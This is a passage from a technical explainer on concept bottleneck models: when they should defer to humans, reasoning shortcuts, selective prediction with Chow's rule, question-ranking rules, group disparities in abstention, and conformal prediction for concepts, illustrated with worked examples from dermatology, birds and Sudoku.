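Mukherjee and colleagues justify the human review differently, arguing that people may reasonably disagree about an ambiguous text even when the model matches the majority. That is a good reason to leave a contested judgement to a person, provided the text contains enough information to judge. Restaurant reviews in the two ambiguous groups averaged four words, compared with 12 in the others, and no reader can tell from the single word "Disappointing" how noisy a restaurant was.

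A second experiment appears to favour asking about the most ambiguous concepts over those with the most disagreement, but it doesn't settle the question. Replacing the most ambiguous concepts with their labelled values raised accuracy on the restaurant reviews by 18.7 points, while replacing those with the most disagreement raised it by 6.4. However, the paper describes replacing five concepts in a dataset that has four, in which case both strategies should have replaced them all and given the same gain. On a set of film reviews the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points, but a language model had written the concept labels for that set, and there was no record of human disagreement.

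### Concepts that are wrong with high confidence

Everything so far relies on the detectors outputting some uncertainty. That uncertainty can disappear when a model takes a *reasoning shortcut*, reaching the right outcomes through concepts that don't match their names. Researchers have studied these shortcuts mainly in neuro-symbolic models, where the second part of the model is a fixed logical rule.

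*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If training supplies only the correct action, the "red light" detector can learn to respond to both, and the car still stops whenever it should. But suppose the rule changes to let the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. When a pedestrian steps into the road in an emergency, the model detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on.

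Deferral can expose the same fault under the original rule. Suppose the car has stopped for a pedestrian that the model has registered only as a red light. The system defers the red-light concept to a remote operator, who correctly reports that the light is not red. Both concepts are now 0, so under the rule the car goes, which endangers the pedestrian.

Training on outcomes does not correct the shortcut, because the outcomes it produces are correct. Marconato and colleagues report that such models tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes the same combination of accurate outcomes and confident, wrong concepts.

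Whether a shortcut is possible depends partly on the rule. If the outcome is 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, the four combinations of two yes-or-no concepts give four different outcomes, so a model trained on all of them must learn both concepts to predict the outcome correctly every time. If the outcome is "*c*₁ or *c*₂", three combinations give the same outcome, so the model can confuse them and still predict it correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. Marconato and colleagues describe software that estimates, before training, how many shortcuts a task allows.

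The most direct remedy is to train on concept labels, as ordinary concept bottleneck models do. But in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Marconato and colleagues list concept labels as sufficient on several arithmetic and logic tasks but not on a driving dataset.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats misaligned concepts as a form of uncertainty and offers a way to measure it. A developer trains several models separately, then connects one model's concept detector to another's outcome predictor. If "red" means the same thing in both models, the combination should still work. The researchers tested this on pictures of coloured shapes with ten concepts, varying the weight λ that joint training gives to concept errors.

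| Weight on concept errors | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with another model's detector | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With the lowest weight, the concept predictions were about as accurate as coin flips, yet the models solved the task almost perfectly. Training one detector with five outcome predictors at once raised the swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 to 48.6 per cent, but raised agreement with the true concepts only to 62.3 per cent. On the bird photographs, with λ at 1, swapping lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The swap test detects concepts whose meanings differ between models. If every detector responds to rulers instead of blood vessels, swapping works perfectly and does not reveal the fault, so developers also need to compare the concepts with trusted labels.

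Another approach aims to make a model uncertain about the concepts that its task does not determine. *BEARS*, a method that Marconato and colleagues review, trains an ensemble and pushes its members towards different shortcuts. One member may mistake pedestrians for red lights, while another mistakes red lights for pedestrians. Their average prediction is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which they agree. Five to ten members are enough in practice. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) found that standard uncertainty methods did not produce this selective uncertainty, and that probabilistic concept models improved calibration but did less well than the BEARS ensemble.

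A single detector often cannot represent this doubt because it gives each concept a separate probability. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that models that treat concepts as independent cannot represent some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the task is only to decide whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, are different. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves all the answers unchanged, so for a picture of "1, 0" a model that accounts for the shortcut should give half its probability to "1, 0" and half to "0, 1". If the model treats the digits as independent, the closest it can get is to give each digit a 50 per cent probability of being 1. This also gives a quarter of the probability to "0, 0" and a quarter to "1, 1", both of which imply the wrong answer. An ensemble avoids the problem because one member can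 predict "1, 0" while another predicts "0, 1".

Recalibration cannot repair a mislabelled concept. Suppose a detector gives irregular vessels a probability of 0.95 whenever a ruler lies beside the lesion, but only 60 per cent of those lesions have irregular vessels. With correct labels, recalibration lowers the figure to 0.60. The clinic then refers every picture with a ruler to a person, which is safer, but the detector still responds to rulers. If the calibration labels contain the same mistake, 0.95 may look correct and recalibration will leave it unchanged. Renaming the concept afterwards works only if the model has exchanged one concept for another, not if a single detector responds to two different things.

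### Concept labels written by language models

Wrong labels are a particular risk when software writes them. Typically, a language model lists the features that distinguish each class, and a vision-language model, which compares images with text, marks which of those features appear in each picture. Debole and colleagues tested three such systems on datasets that also had human concept labels. On photographs of faces, all three had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 for predicting the outcome, but between 0.54 and 0.58 for the concepts. Across the four datasets, the systems' calibration errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.89.

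Debole and colleagues' own method adds human annotations on 340 images. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates each concept in a new image from the annotated images that the vision-language model treats as similar, and its uncertainty rises when there are few similar images. Its calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets. On skin images its concept score was only about 0.67, so it still made many mistakes, but its probabilities reflected those mistakes far better. The concepts in that dataset were seven types of lesion, which are closer to diagnoses than to features a non-specialist could check.

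Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, seek a mathematical guarantee for automatic labels. They keep a label if the vision-language model's confidence passes a threshold, which they set on separate calibration images using conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction. The guarantee limits the average of three losses, which measure whether the kept concepts fit the image better than the concepts of other classes do, cover the features listed for the class, and differ from one another.

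None of the three losses counts wrong labels. Adding a concept to the kept set never raises any of them, even if the concept is absent from the picture, so a stricter limit can force the method to accept labels with lower confidence. The resulting model identified 75.5 per cent of birds, against 74.4 per cent for the better of two earlier systems. Li and Huai's measures do not include agreement with human concept labels, so they place no limit on how often the labels are wrong.

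People can bound the error rate of a concept's labels by checking a random sample. If 300 labels contain no mistakes, the error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If 15 are wrong, it probably lies between 3 and 8 per cent. They should sample "present" and "absent" labels separately, because a mixed sample for a rare concept would contain almost only "absent" labels and reveal little about the "present" ones.

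## Deciding when to abstain and which concept to ask about

Calibrated probabilities show how uncertain each concept is, but an uncertain concept does not always make the decision uncertain. A system therefore needs one rule for when to abstain and another for which concept to ask about when it does.

### Chow's rule and the price of abstaining

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. The remaining cases can go to a human expert or a more powerful model, or prompt further data collection, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes. The share of cases the system decides without a person is its *automation coverage* (or coverage).

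The standard rule for abstaining comes from Chi-Keung Chow. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the cost-based model of abstention. Under *Chow's rule*, the system abstains if the probability of its likeliest answer falls below a threshold determined by the costs. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs as much as 20 reviews by a dermatologist, and a review always gives the right diagnosis. The system should then answer only if the chance of error is below 1 in 20, so the threshold is 95 per cent. If a missed melanoma costs 100 reviews and a false alarm costs five, the two answers need different thresholds. The system should call a lesion harmless only if the probability of melanoma is below 1 per cent, and call it melanoma only if the probability is above 80 per cent.

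A stricter threshold raises accuracy and lowers coverage. For example, a calibrated system assessing 1,000 lesions might be 99 per cent confident about 400 of them, 93 per cent about 300, 80 per cent about 200 and 60 per cent about 100.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89.5% |
| 75% | 90% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 70% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 40% | 99.0% |

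For a yes-or-no outcome, Joren and colleagues express the threshold as a number τ. The system answers yes when the outcome's probability is above 1 − τ, answers no when it is below τ, and abstains in between. If the probability is calibrated, the outcome is present in at least 1 − τ of the cases answered yes and absent in at least 1 − τ of the cases answered no. Accuracy across all answered cases is therefore at least 1 − τ.

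The result depends on how well the final outcome prediction is calibrated, and well-calibrated concepts do not ensure good calibration there if the outcome predictor combines them badly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For an uncalibrated predictor, Joren and colleagues suggest treating the output as a score rather than a probability and choosing τ by testing on labelled cases.

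### How a conceptual safeguard computes its confidence

Joren and colleagues call their system a *conceptual safeguard*. It starts from an independently trained bottleneck, whose outcome predictor *f* expects every concept to be 0 or 1, while the detectors supply probabilities. Rounding the probabilities would discard the doubt they express. The safeguard instead runs *f* on every combination of concept values and averages the results, weighting each combination by its probability. If *q_k* is the probability of concept *k*, and *c_k* is its value in combination *c*, the average is

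*f*(*q*) = Σ_c *f*(*c*) × Π_k *q_k*^(*c_k*) (1 − *q_k*)^(1 − *c_k*).

This step is called *uncertainty propagation*. Suppose there are two concepts, with *q*₁ = 0.5 and *q*₂ = 0.85.

| *c*₁ | *c*₂ | Outcome probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.425 | 0.3740 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.425 | 0.4080 |

The products add up to 0.791. With τ = 0.1, the safeguard abstains when this sum is between 0.1 and 0.9, so it abstains here. Rounding both concept probabilities up to 1 would have given 0.96 and an immediate answer, ignoring the 15 per cent chance that *c*₂ is absent.

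The number of combinations doubles with each added concept. The 17 concepts in the melanoma task have 131,072 combinations, which a computer can work through, but the 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³. For long lists of concepts, Joren and colleagues average over a random sample of combinations.

The formula gives the right probability under two assumptions. One is that the image adds no information about the outcome once the concepts are known. This assumption fails whenever the concept list is incomplete, as most are, because the formula leaves out any warning sign that is not on the list.

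The other assumption is that the concepts are independent given the image. It can fail in either direction. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 95 per cent if at least one of two concepts is present and 5 per cent if neither is.

- If the concepts exclude each other, and the detector knows that one is present but not which, each has a probability of 50 per cent. The right outcome probability is 0.95. The safeguard computes 0.725, because it gives a quarter of the weight to "neither", and abstains needlessly. Its melanoma task has concepts of this kind, since Joren and colleagues split seven multiple-choice annotations into 17 yes-or-no concepts.
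- If the concepts always occur together, and each has a probability of 80 per cent, the right outcome probability is 0.77. The safeguard computes 0.914 and answers when it should have asked. Glare that obscures two related features at once could have this effect.

### Ranking concepts by gain

When the safeguard abstains, it scores each concept by how much a person's answer would be likely to move the outcome probability:

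gain = *q*(1 − *q*) × (outcome if present − outcome if absent)².

This is the variance of the outcome probability over the two possible answers. It is low if the detector is already almost sure of the concept or if the concept hardly affects the outcome.

In the two-concept example, learning *c*₁ would move the outcome probability to 0.831 or 0.751, a difference of 0.08, so the gain is 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0016. Learning *c*₂ would move it to 0.92 or 0.06, a difference of 0.86, so the gain is 0.1275 × 0.86² ≈ 0.094. The safeguard therefore asks about *c*₂, even though the detector is much less certain about *c*₁. Either answer about *c*₂ would settle the case by moving the outcome probability out of the middle band, which neither answer about *c*₁ would do.

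Joren and colleagues apply the rule to a batch of abstentions. The algorithm ranks every pair of image and concept by gain and works down the list, subtracting the cost of each question from the budget until it runs out. A clinic can prepare such a list overnight. But the ranking does not account for cost, so a high-cost question comes before a lower-cost one with slightly less gain.

The rule also ignores the threshold. For example, suppose a case has an outcome probability of 0.85 and τ = 0.1. Concept A has a probability of 0.9, and asking about it would move the outcome probability to 0.89 or 0.49, for a gain of 0.0144. Concept B has a probability of 0.5, and asking about it would move the outcome probability to 0.95 or 0.75, for a gain of 0.01. The rule picks A, which can't settle the case, over B, which would settle it half the time. If the aim is to resolve as many cases as possible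 with one question each, a better score is the probability that the answer moves the outcome probability out of the middle band.

### What the safeguard achieved

Joren and colleagues tested the safeguard on six tasks. The table shows coverage for two of them at τ = 0.05 with a 20 per cent *confirmation budget*, which limits how much the simulated person may check. The baseline is the same bottleneck without uncertainty propagation.

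| Method | Flycatchers | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no questions | 26.9% | 0% |
| Baseline, random questions | 46.2% | 8.6% |
| Uncertainty propagated, no questions | 0% | 4.3% |
| Uncertainty propagated, random questions | 63.5% | – |
| Uncertainty propagated, targeted questions | 84.6% | 52.9% |

On flycatchers, propagation helped only when combined with questions. Without questions, it lowered coverage from 26.9 per cent to zero. Choosing the questions by gain added 21 points over choosing them at random.

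These figures are rough. They match whole numbers of images out of 52 for flycatchers and 70 for melanoma, so the test sets were probably that small, and one flycatcher image changes coverage by about 2 points. Coverage with targeted questions fell from 100 per cent with a 10 per cent budget to 84.6 per cent with a 20 per cent budget, although more checking should not lower it. The simulated person always gave the right answer, and none of the six tasks involved distribution shift.

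The advantage over a model without concepts also varied. On melanoma, an end-to-end network covered no cases at any of the four thresholds tested. On warblers, the same kind of network covered 86 per cent of cases at τ = 0.05 without human input, compared with 90 per cent for the safeguard with human input. For skin cancer diagnosis at that threshold, the full method with a 20 per cent budget covered no cases. A developer should therefore compare a safeguard with an ordinary selective classifier before paying for concept labels.

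### Other rules for choosing the concept

The simplest alternative is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 50 per cent. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) calls this policy commonly used and effective. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compared it with several others. In its bird experiments, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first.

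No rule was best on every dataset. On a set of skin images, the rule that picks the concept with the largest expected change in the predicted outcome did best, though its lead over random choice was smaller. A third rule, which picks the concept expected to reduce the entropy of the outcome most, did worse than random choice when the outcome predictor had learned from estimated concepts instead of true ones. On synthetic data, the same rule ranged from worse than random to best of the usable rules, depending on how many classes had similar concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found similar variation. After five answers, one of its comparison models identified 88 per cent of birds when the system asked about the most uncertain concepts first and 84 per cent when it chose concepts by expected entropy reduction. On CIFAR-10, expected entropy reduction did better, with 79 per cent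 against 71.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* combines several considerations. Its score for a concept is

α × uncertainty + β × importance − γ × cost,

with the three weights tuned on labelled cases. On chest x-rays, the researchers set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for concepts that are easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to judge. Across birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, the method improved results by 5 to 10 per cent over competing methods after five questions. On birds, uncertainty and importance each worked better alone than a fixed order of questions, and best together.

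This score doesn't transfer directly to a conceptual safeguard. It measures a concept's importance by averaging the outcome probabilities that the possible answers would produce, then comparing that average with the current probability. In a safeguard the two are always equal, so every concept would have zero importance, and with equal costs the score would pick the most uncertain one. In the two-concept example, the average is 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.791, which is also the current probability.

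The paper's illustrations of good questions also show a weakness of the simulation. For one photograph, the system asks about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the wing shape, which closed wings hide. A real person couldn't answer either question from the photograph, but the simulated person could because the bird labels describe the whole species rather than the individual picture. Recording "I can't see it" as "absent" can also add errors. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* took bird photographs on which every concept estimate was already right and set the concepts that were not visible to "absent". The error rose to more than seven times its starting level. A better response is to leave the estimate unchanged and ask about something visible.

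Rules that score one concept at a time can also miss pairs that matter only together. Suppose the outcome is likely if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each has a probability of 50 per cent. Learning either concept alone leaves the outcome at 50 per cent, so both have zero gain, although learning both would settle the case. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, address this with a rule that tries to separate cases with different diagnoses. For each concept, it adds up

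(probability of the answer)³ × (remaining doubt about the diagnosis)

over the possible answers, and picks the concept with the lowest total. The remaining doubt is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses. For a given number of questions, the rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value of its own objective.

In a simulation with one such pair among eight concepts, ReCAP reached 80 per cent accuracy after two questions and at least 81 per cent after three or more. A standard rule based on information gain stayed between 70 and 81 per cent with two to seven questions. With only one question, ReCAP did worse (51 against 62 per cent), because one concept in the pair is useless without the other. It also lost its advantage when the pair mattered little.

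To find a short, correct explanation for a diagnosis, ReCAP queries the machine's own concept detector, which may abstain, and never a person. On five medical datasets, it used an average of two concepts per case, and 85 per cent of its explanations contained no wrong concept, against 65 per cent for the strongest competitor. It would need some adaptation to choose questions for people. In the two-concept example, with *q*₁ and *q*₂ as the chances of a "yes", its totals are about 0.082 for *c*₁ and 0.091 for *c*₂. Because the cubed probabilities favour questions with evenly balanced answers, it would ask about *c*₁, even though the answer can't settle the case.

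Two other recent designs change the questioning procedure. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds on the safeguard by training many different models that perform about equally well. The system answers if their weighted vote passes a threshold, and otherwise asks about more concepts until the budget runs out. In a beaver recognition test, it answered more cases than the earlier approach, with fewer questions and higher accuracy. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same order of questions for every case, starting with informative concepts that do not repeat one another. On photographs of faces with 40 concepts, it came close to perfect accuracy after three corrections. A fixed order is easier for staff to learn, but it will sometimes include questions about concepts the detector can already identify.

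### Counting the cost of questions

Coverage flatters a system that asks many questions, because it counts a case as automated even if a person has checked half its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore subtract the checking:

work saved = coverage − average share of concepts a person checks.

They tested this on pictures of completed Sudoku grids, both valid and invalid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. They required 99 per cent accuracy on the answered grids. To choose questions, they used a variant of the gain rule that takes the plain difference between the two outcomes instead of its square and divides by the cost of the question. Uncertainty counts for more without the square, so a concept at 50 per cent that would shift the outcome by 0.2 scores higher than one at 95 per cent that would shift it by 0.6, while the squared rule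 reverses that order.

The table gives the results for a plain bottleneck on sharp and coarse images.

| Concepts checked per deferred grid | Coverage, sharp | Work saved, sharp | Coverage, coarse | Work saved, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% | 81.0% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| No limit | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

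An end-to-end network could answer less than 5 per cent of grids at the same accuracy, so most of the benefit came from splitting the task into concepts. The first few questions saved a little more work. Further checking raised coverage but took about as much effort as it saved, or more. The sharp-image figures have standard errors of 6 to 12 points, so the drop from 81.9 to 74.5 per cent could be due to chance.

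The benefit of asking a person is also small because answers about concepts cannot remove a model's uncertainty about the rule that links them to the outcome. On sharp images, three of the four architectures tested still abstained on 38 to 49 per cent of their deferred grids after a person had checked every concept. Their outcome predictors had learned the rule from examples, and their predictions remained uncertain for grids that broke only a few constraints. Where the rule is known, as in Sudoku or in checking a form for missing sections, a developer can write it into the model, and correct answers about every concept then always determine the outcome.

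Small concept errors add up. With the coarse images, each detector was only a few points less accurate, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. A decision that requires many conditions to hold at once will therefore trigger far more questions when image quality drops, which may also be when the people answering them are busiest.

### Unequal effects on groups

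The guarantee of 1 − τ is an average over all answered cases, so it can hold even when abstention makes results worse for one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining usually raises average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups. The invented figures below illustrate this with a skin classifier that abstains below 90 per cent confidence but makes some confident mistakes on dark skin.

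| | Light skin (900 images) | Dark skin (100 images) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 96% | 74% | 93.8% |
| Coverage with abstention | 89% | 30% | 83% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 98% | 60% | 96.6% |

Overall accuracy rises and stays well above the promised 90 per cent. But for patients with dark skin, accuracy falls from 74 to 60 per cent, because the system abstains on many images it would have got right and answers many others incorrectly. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, links the effect to spurious correlations, such as a detector's reliance on rulers.

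A system can be equally accurate across groups on the cases it answers and still treat those groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that predictive uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so the system defers more of their cases. Whether this harms them depends on the review that follows. Deferral may be better than an automatic answer if a dermatologist reviews the case promptly, but worse if the patient waits three weeks.

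This evidence comes from classifiers without concepts. Joren and colleagues expect the same problem in their safeguard and warn that its source may be hard to find, since it could lie in the concept labels, the choice of concepts or the interaction of several parts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example involving labels. Most black terns in the bird photographs have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The labels give every bird the majority value for its species, so a truthful answer about a tern with white underparts can lead the model to the wrong species, while the false answer "black" leads it to the right one.

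*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that abstention can work well for models that are equally accurate on all groups before they abstain. The survey describes a training method that moves towards this, group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the group with the highest error. Joren and colleagues suggest that a suitable choice of questions may also reduce disparities. Ranking questions by gain alone is unlikely to reduce them, because a detector that is confidently wrong about a group produces very small gains. At *q* = 0.02, the factor *q*(1 − *q*) is below 0.02, compared with 0.25 at *q* = 0.5. A clinic could reserve some of its questions for randomly chosen cases from each group, including cases the system would have answered. It could also use those checks to measure coverage and accuracy for each group.

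## Setting the threshold with a conformal guarantee

Thresholds such as the clinic's range of 20 to 80 per cent work as intended only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated. *Conformal prediction* uses labelled cases to choose a cut-off, then outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. The rate at which the sets contain the true answer is their *conformal coverage*, which is different from automation coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

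The calibration cases and the new case must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Patients who arrive at random from one population are exchangeable. If the population or the camera changes, the guarantee no longer holds. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method are designed to restore it.

### One concept, step by step

Split conformal prediction, the common version, keeps the calibration images separate from the training images. If a clinic wants its prediction sets for "irregular vessels" to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, the permitted error rate α is 10 per cent.

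1. Dermatologists label 99 images that the detector did not train on.
2. The developer gives each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability the detector gave to the true value. If the detector put irregular vessels at 0.8, the score is 0.2 when they are present and 0.8 when they are absent.
3. The developer sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.72.
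4. For each new image, the system keeps every value that would score 0.72 or less, which means every value with a probability of at least 0.28.

If the detector gives "present" a probability of 0.8 for a new image, the system keeps only that label and acts on it. At 0.6, it keeps both "present" and "absent" (0.4), so it asks a person. With this cut-off, it asks whenever the probability of "present" is between 0.28 and 0.72. Some robots also ask for help when their set has more than one member.

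The method works because the new image's true score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true value. This holds whatever the quality of the detector, but a worse detector gets a higher cut-off, so the system defers to a human more often.

*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) notes that the 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. A clinic calibrates once and may use the result for months, so its actual rate depends on which 99 images it labelled. That rate will usually lie between about 83 and 95 per cent. With 999 images, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 per cent.

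### Empty sets

Suppose a better detector has a 90th score of 0.35. The system then keeps only values with a probability of at least 0.65, so if the detector gives "present" a probability of 0.6, the system keeps neither "present" nor "absent". This empty set is always wrong, because the vessels are either irregular or not. Empty sets appear here because the detector makes fewer mistakes than α permits, and the method fills the remaining error allowance by giving no answer on the images where the detector is least sure.

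The system should treat such a set as a reason to ask. In this example, lowering the error rate α would at first produce fewer questions, because the cut-off rises from 0.35 towards 0.5, where every set has exactly one value and the system never asks. If α falls further, the cut-off passes 0.5, sets with two values appear, and the system starts asking again.

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that when many sets are empty, the remaining answers are mostly right. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives an example from breast cancer data with a target coverage of 80 per cent. Almost 19 per cent of the sets were empty, and the rest contained one value each. If coverage was exactly 80 per cent, about 1 per cent of these single answers were wrong.

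Some implementations add the most likely value to every empty set. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) measured the effect on BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. In the test with exchangeable data, 2.6 per cent of sets were empty, and filling them raised coverage from 90.6 to 93.0 per cent, so the added value was nearly always right. That method includes a random element, which can leave a set empty even when the model is confident. With the simple score used above, a set is empty only when the probability is near 50 per cent, so filling it would make the system act on its most doubtful cases.

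An empty set can also mean that the input is unfamiliar. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) describes an algorithm that abstains when a case resembles none of the known classes. The probabilities of "present" and "absent" can't reveal this because they always add up to 100 per cent, so an unfamiliar image can still get a confident answer.

### What the average leaves out

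The guarantee covers all cases together, including those on which the system asks. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) observes that for a yes-or-no question, a set with both values is always right and an empty set always wrong. All other errors must therefore come from the single values, which are the ones the system acts on. If the sets miss the truth in a share α of cases, then

error rate when acting = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single values.

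If α is 10 per cent, 40 per cent of the sets contain both values and none are empty, the system acts on 60 per cent of cases and is wrong in 10/60 of them, or about 17 per cent. So 90 per cent coverage does not mean that nine in ten automatic answers are right. A clinic can estimate the actual error rate by checking how often single-value sets are wrong in a separate labelled sample.

*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) offers a correction for a batch of cases. Its InfoSP procedure reports only sets that rule something out, and makes them slightly larger so that the expected share of reported sets that miss the truth is at most α. For a yes-or-no concept, this turns some single values into pairs, so the system asks more questions. A second procedure, InfoSCOP, uses part of the calibration data to screen out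 cases unlikely to get an informative set. The remaining sets can then be smaller than they would be without any correction.

Coverage can also be poor for a rare value. If 10 per cent of lesions have irregular vessels, a system that always outputs "absent" has 90 per cent coverage and misses every irregular vessel. In the molecule data, the sets with 93.0 per cent coverage overall covered only 78.7 per cent of the minority class. To address this, the developer can calibrate each value separately, as Gazin and colleagues describe. The cut-off for "present" comes from images that have irregular vessels, and the cut-off for "absent" comes from images that do not. Each value then has its own 90 per cent guarantee, but the developer needs enough labelled examples of the rare one.

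Like the conceptual safeguard's accuracy guarantee, conformal coverage can hold on average but fail for a group of patients. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) defines a stronger guarantee, which requires the chosen coverage rate to hold within every listed group. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can achieve this by calibrating each group on its own cases.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and Tao, 2026) addresses groups that nobody has listed by training a second model to predict how likely each case's set is to contain the truth. Low predictions show where coverage is weak, and the researchers use them to choose between conformal methods. A group's coverage rate is still an average over its members, so a patient with an unusual lesion may have a much lower chance of a correct set than others in the same group.

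### Several concepts at once

If a decision depends on 20 concepts, each concept's set has 90 per cent coverage and the errors are independent, all 20 sets contain the truth only 12 per cent of the time. The standard remedy, *Bonferroni's correction*, divides the permitted error among the concepts. To keep the chance of any error to at most 10 per cent, each set can have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of missing the truth. The 10 per cent limit holds even if the errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one set misses the truth is never more than the sum of each set's chance of missing it.

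Such a small error rate needs more calibration data. The cut-off is the score at position 0.995 × (*n* + 1), which exists only if the concept has at least 199 calibration cases. With fewer, the system must keep both values every time. With exactly 199, the cut-off is the highest score in the sample, so one odd or mislabelled image can determine it. If the developer also calibrates "present" separately for a concept found in one image in 50, collecting 199 images that contain it takes about 10,000 randomly chosen images.

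The sets also become large. If the cut-off for a concept is 0.97, the system defers to a human whenever the probability is between 3 and 97 per cent. If eight of the 20 concepts are unresolved for an image, its set contains 256 possible combinations.

When every calibration image has labels for all 20 concepts, a developer can avoid dividing the allowed error among them by giving each image one score, the highest of its concept scores. With 99 calibration images, the 90th lowest score becomes the cut-off for every concept, and all 20 sets contain the true value at once at least 90 per cent of the time. However, the hardest concept raises the cut-off for the others. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024) also scores the whole list at once. Its score is low when the concepts that are present get high probabilities and the others get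 low ones.

For concepts with several possible values, such as leg colour, a developer can also choose a method that favours sets with one member. The method in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) often reduces the share of other sets by as much as 20 per cent and increases average set size only slightly.

### CoCoCo: using a rule to shrink the sets

A known rule linking the concepts to the outcome can eliminate some concept combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues use such a rule in CoCoCo, a method for neuro-symbolic models. CoCoCo builds one conformal set of concept combinations and another of outcomes. It then removes every combination whose outcome is not in the outcome set, and every outcome that none of the original combinations produces. A second pass would change nothing, and the result is the largest pair of sets in which every member has a match in the other.

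One of the CoCoCo tasks uses chest x-rays with four possible findings: a fracture, a collapsed lung, an opaque area, and a nodule or mass. The outcome is a severity code equal to the number of findings. Suppose the concept sets rule out a fracture, confirm an opaque area and leave the other two findings open, so that four combinations are possible. If the outcome set contains only "two findings", CoCoCo keeps two of these combinations, an opaque area with a collapsed lung and an opaque area with a nodule or mass. Both have the same severity, so the system could assign the code without deferring to a human. If the treatment depended on which finding was present, it would still need to defer.

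The true combination survives the revision if the original concept set contained it and the original outcome set contained the true outcome. If each set misses the true value at most 10 per cent of the time, one or both can miss up to 20 per cent of the time, so coverage after the revision is guaranteed to be at least 80 per cent. A clinic that wants 90 per cent must set a lower error rate for each original set, such as 5 per cent, and accept larger sets.

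This guarantee also requires that the rule always give the true outcome when applied to the true concepts. In the x-ray and restaurant-review tasks, the researchers calculated the outcomes from the concept labels, so the rule could not be wrong, but few real diagnoses follow so reliably from a list of findings.

The table gives results for DeepProbLog, a model that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The developers trained it on outcomes alone for the four digit tasks, and on both outcomes and concept labels for the others. The permitted error rate was 10 per cent for each set.

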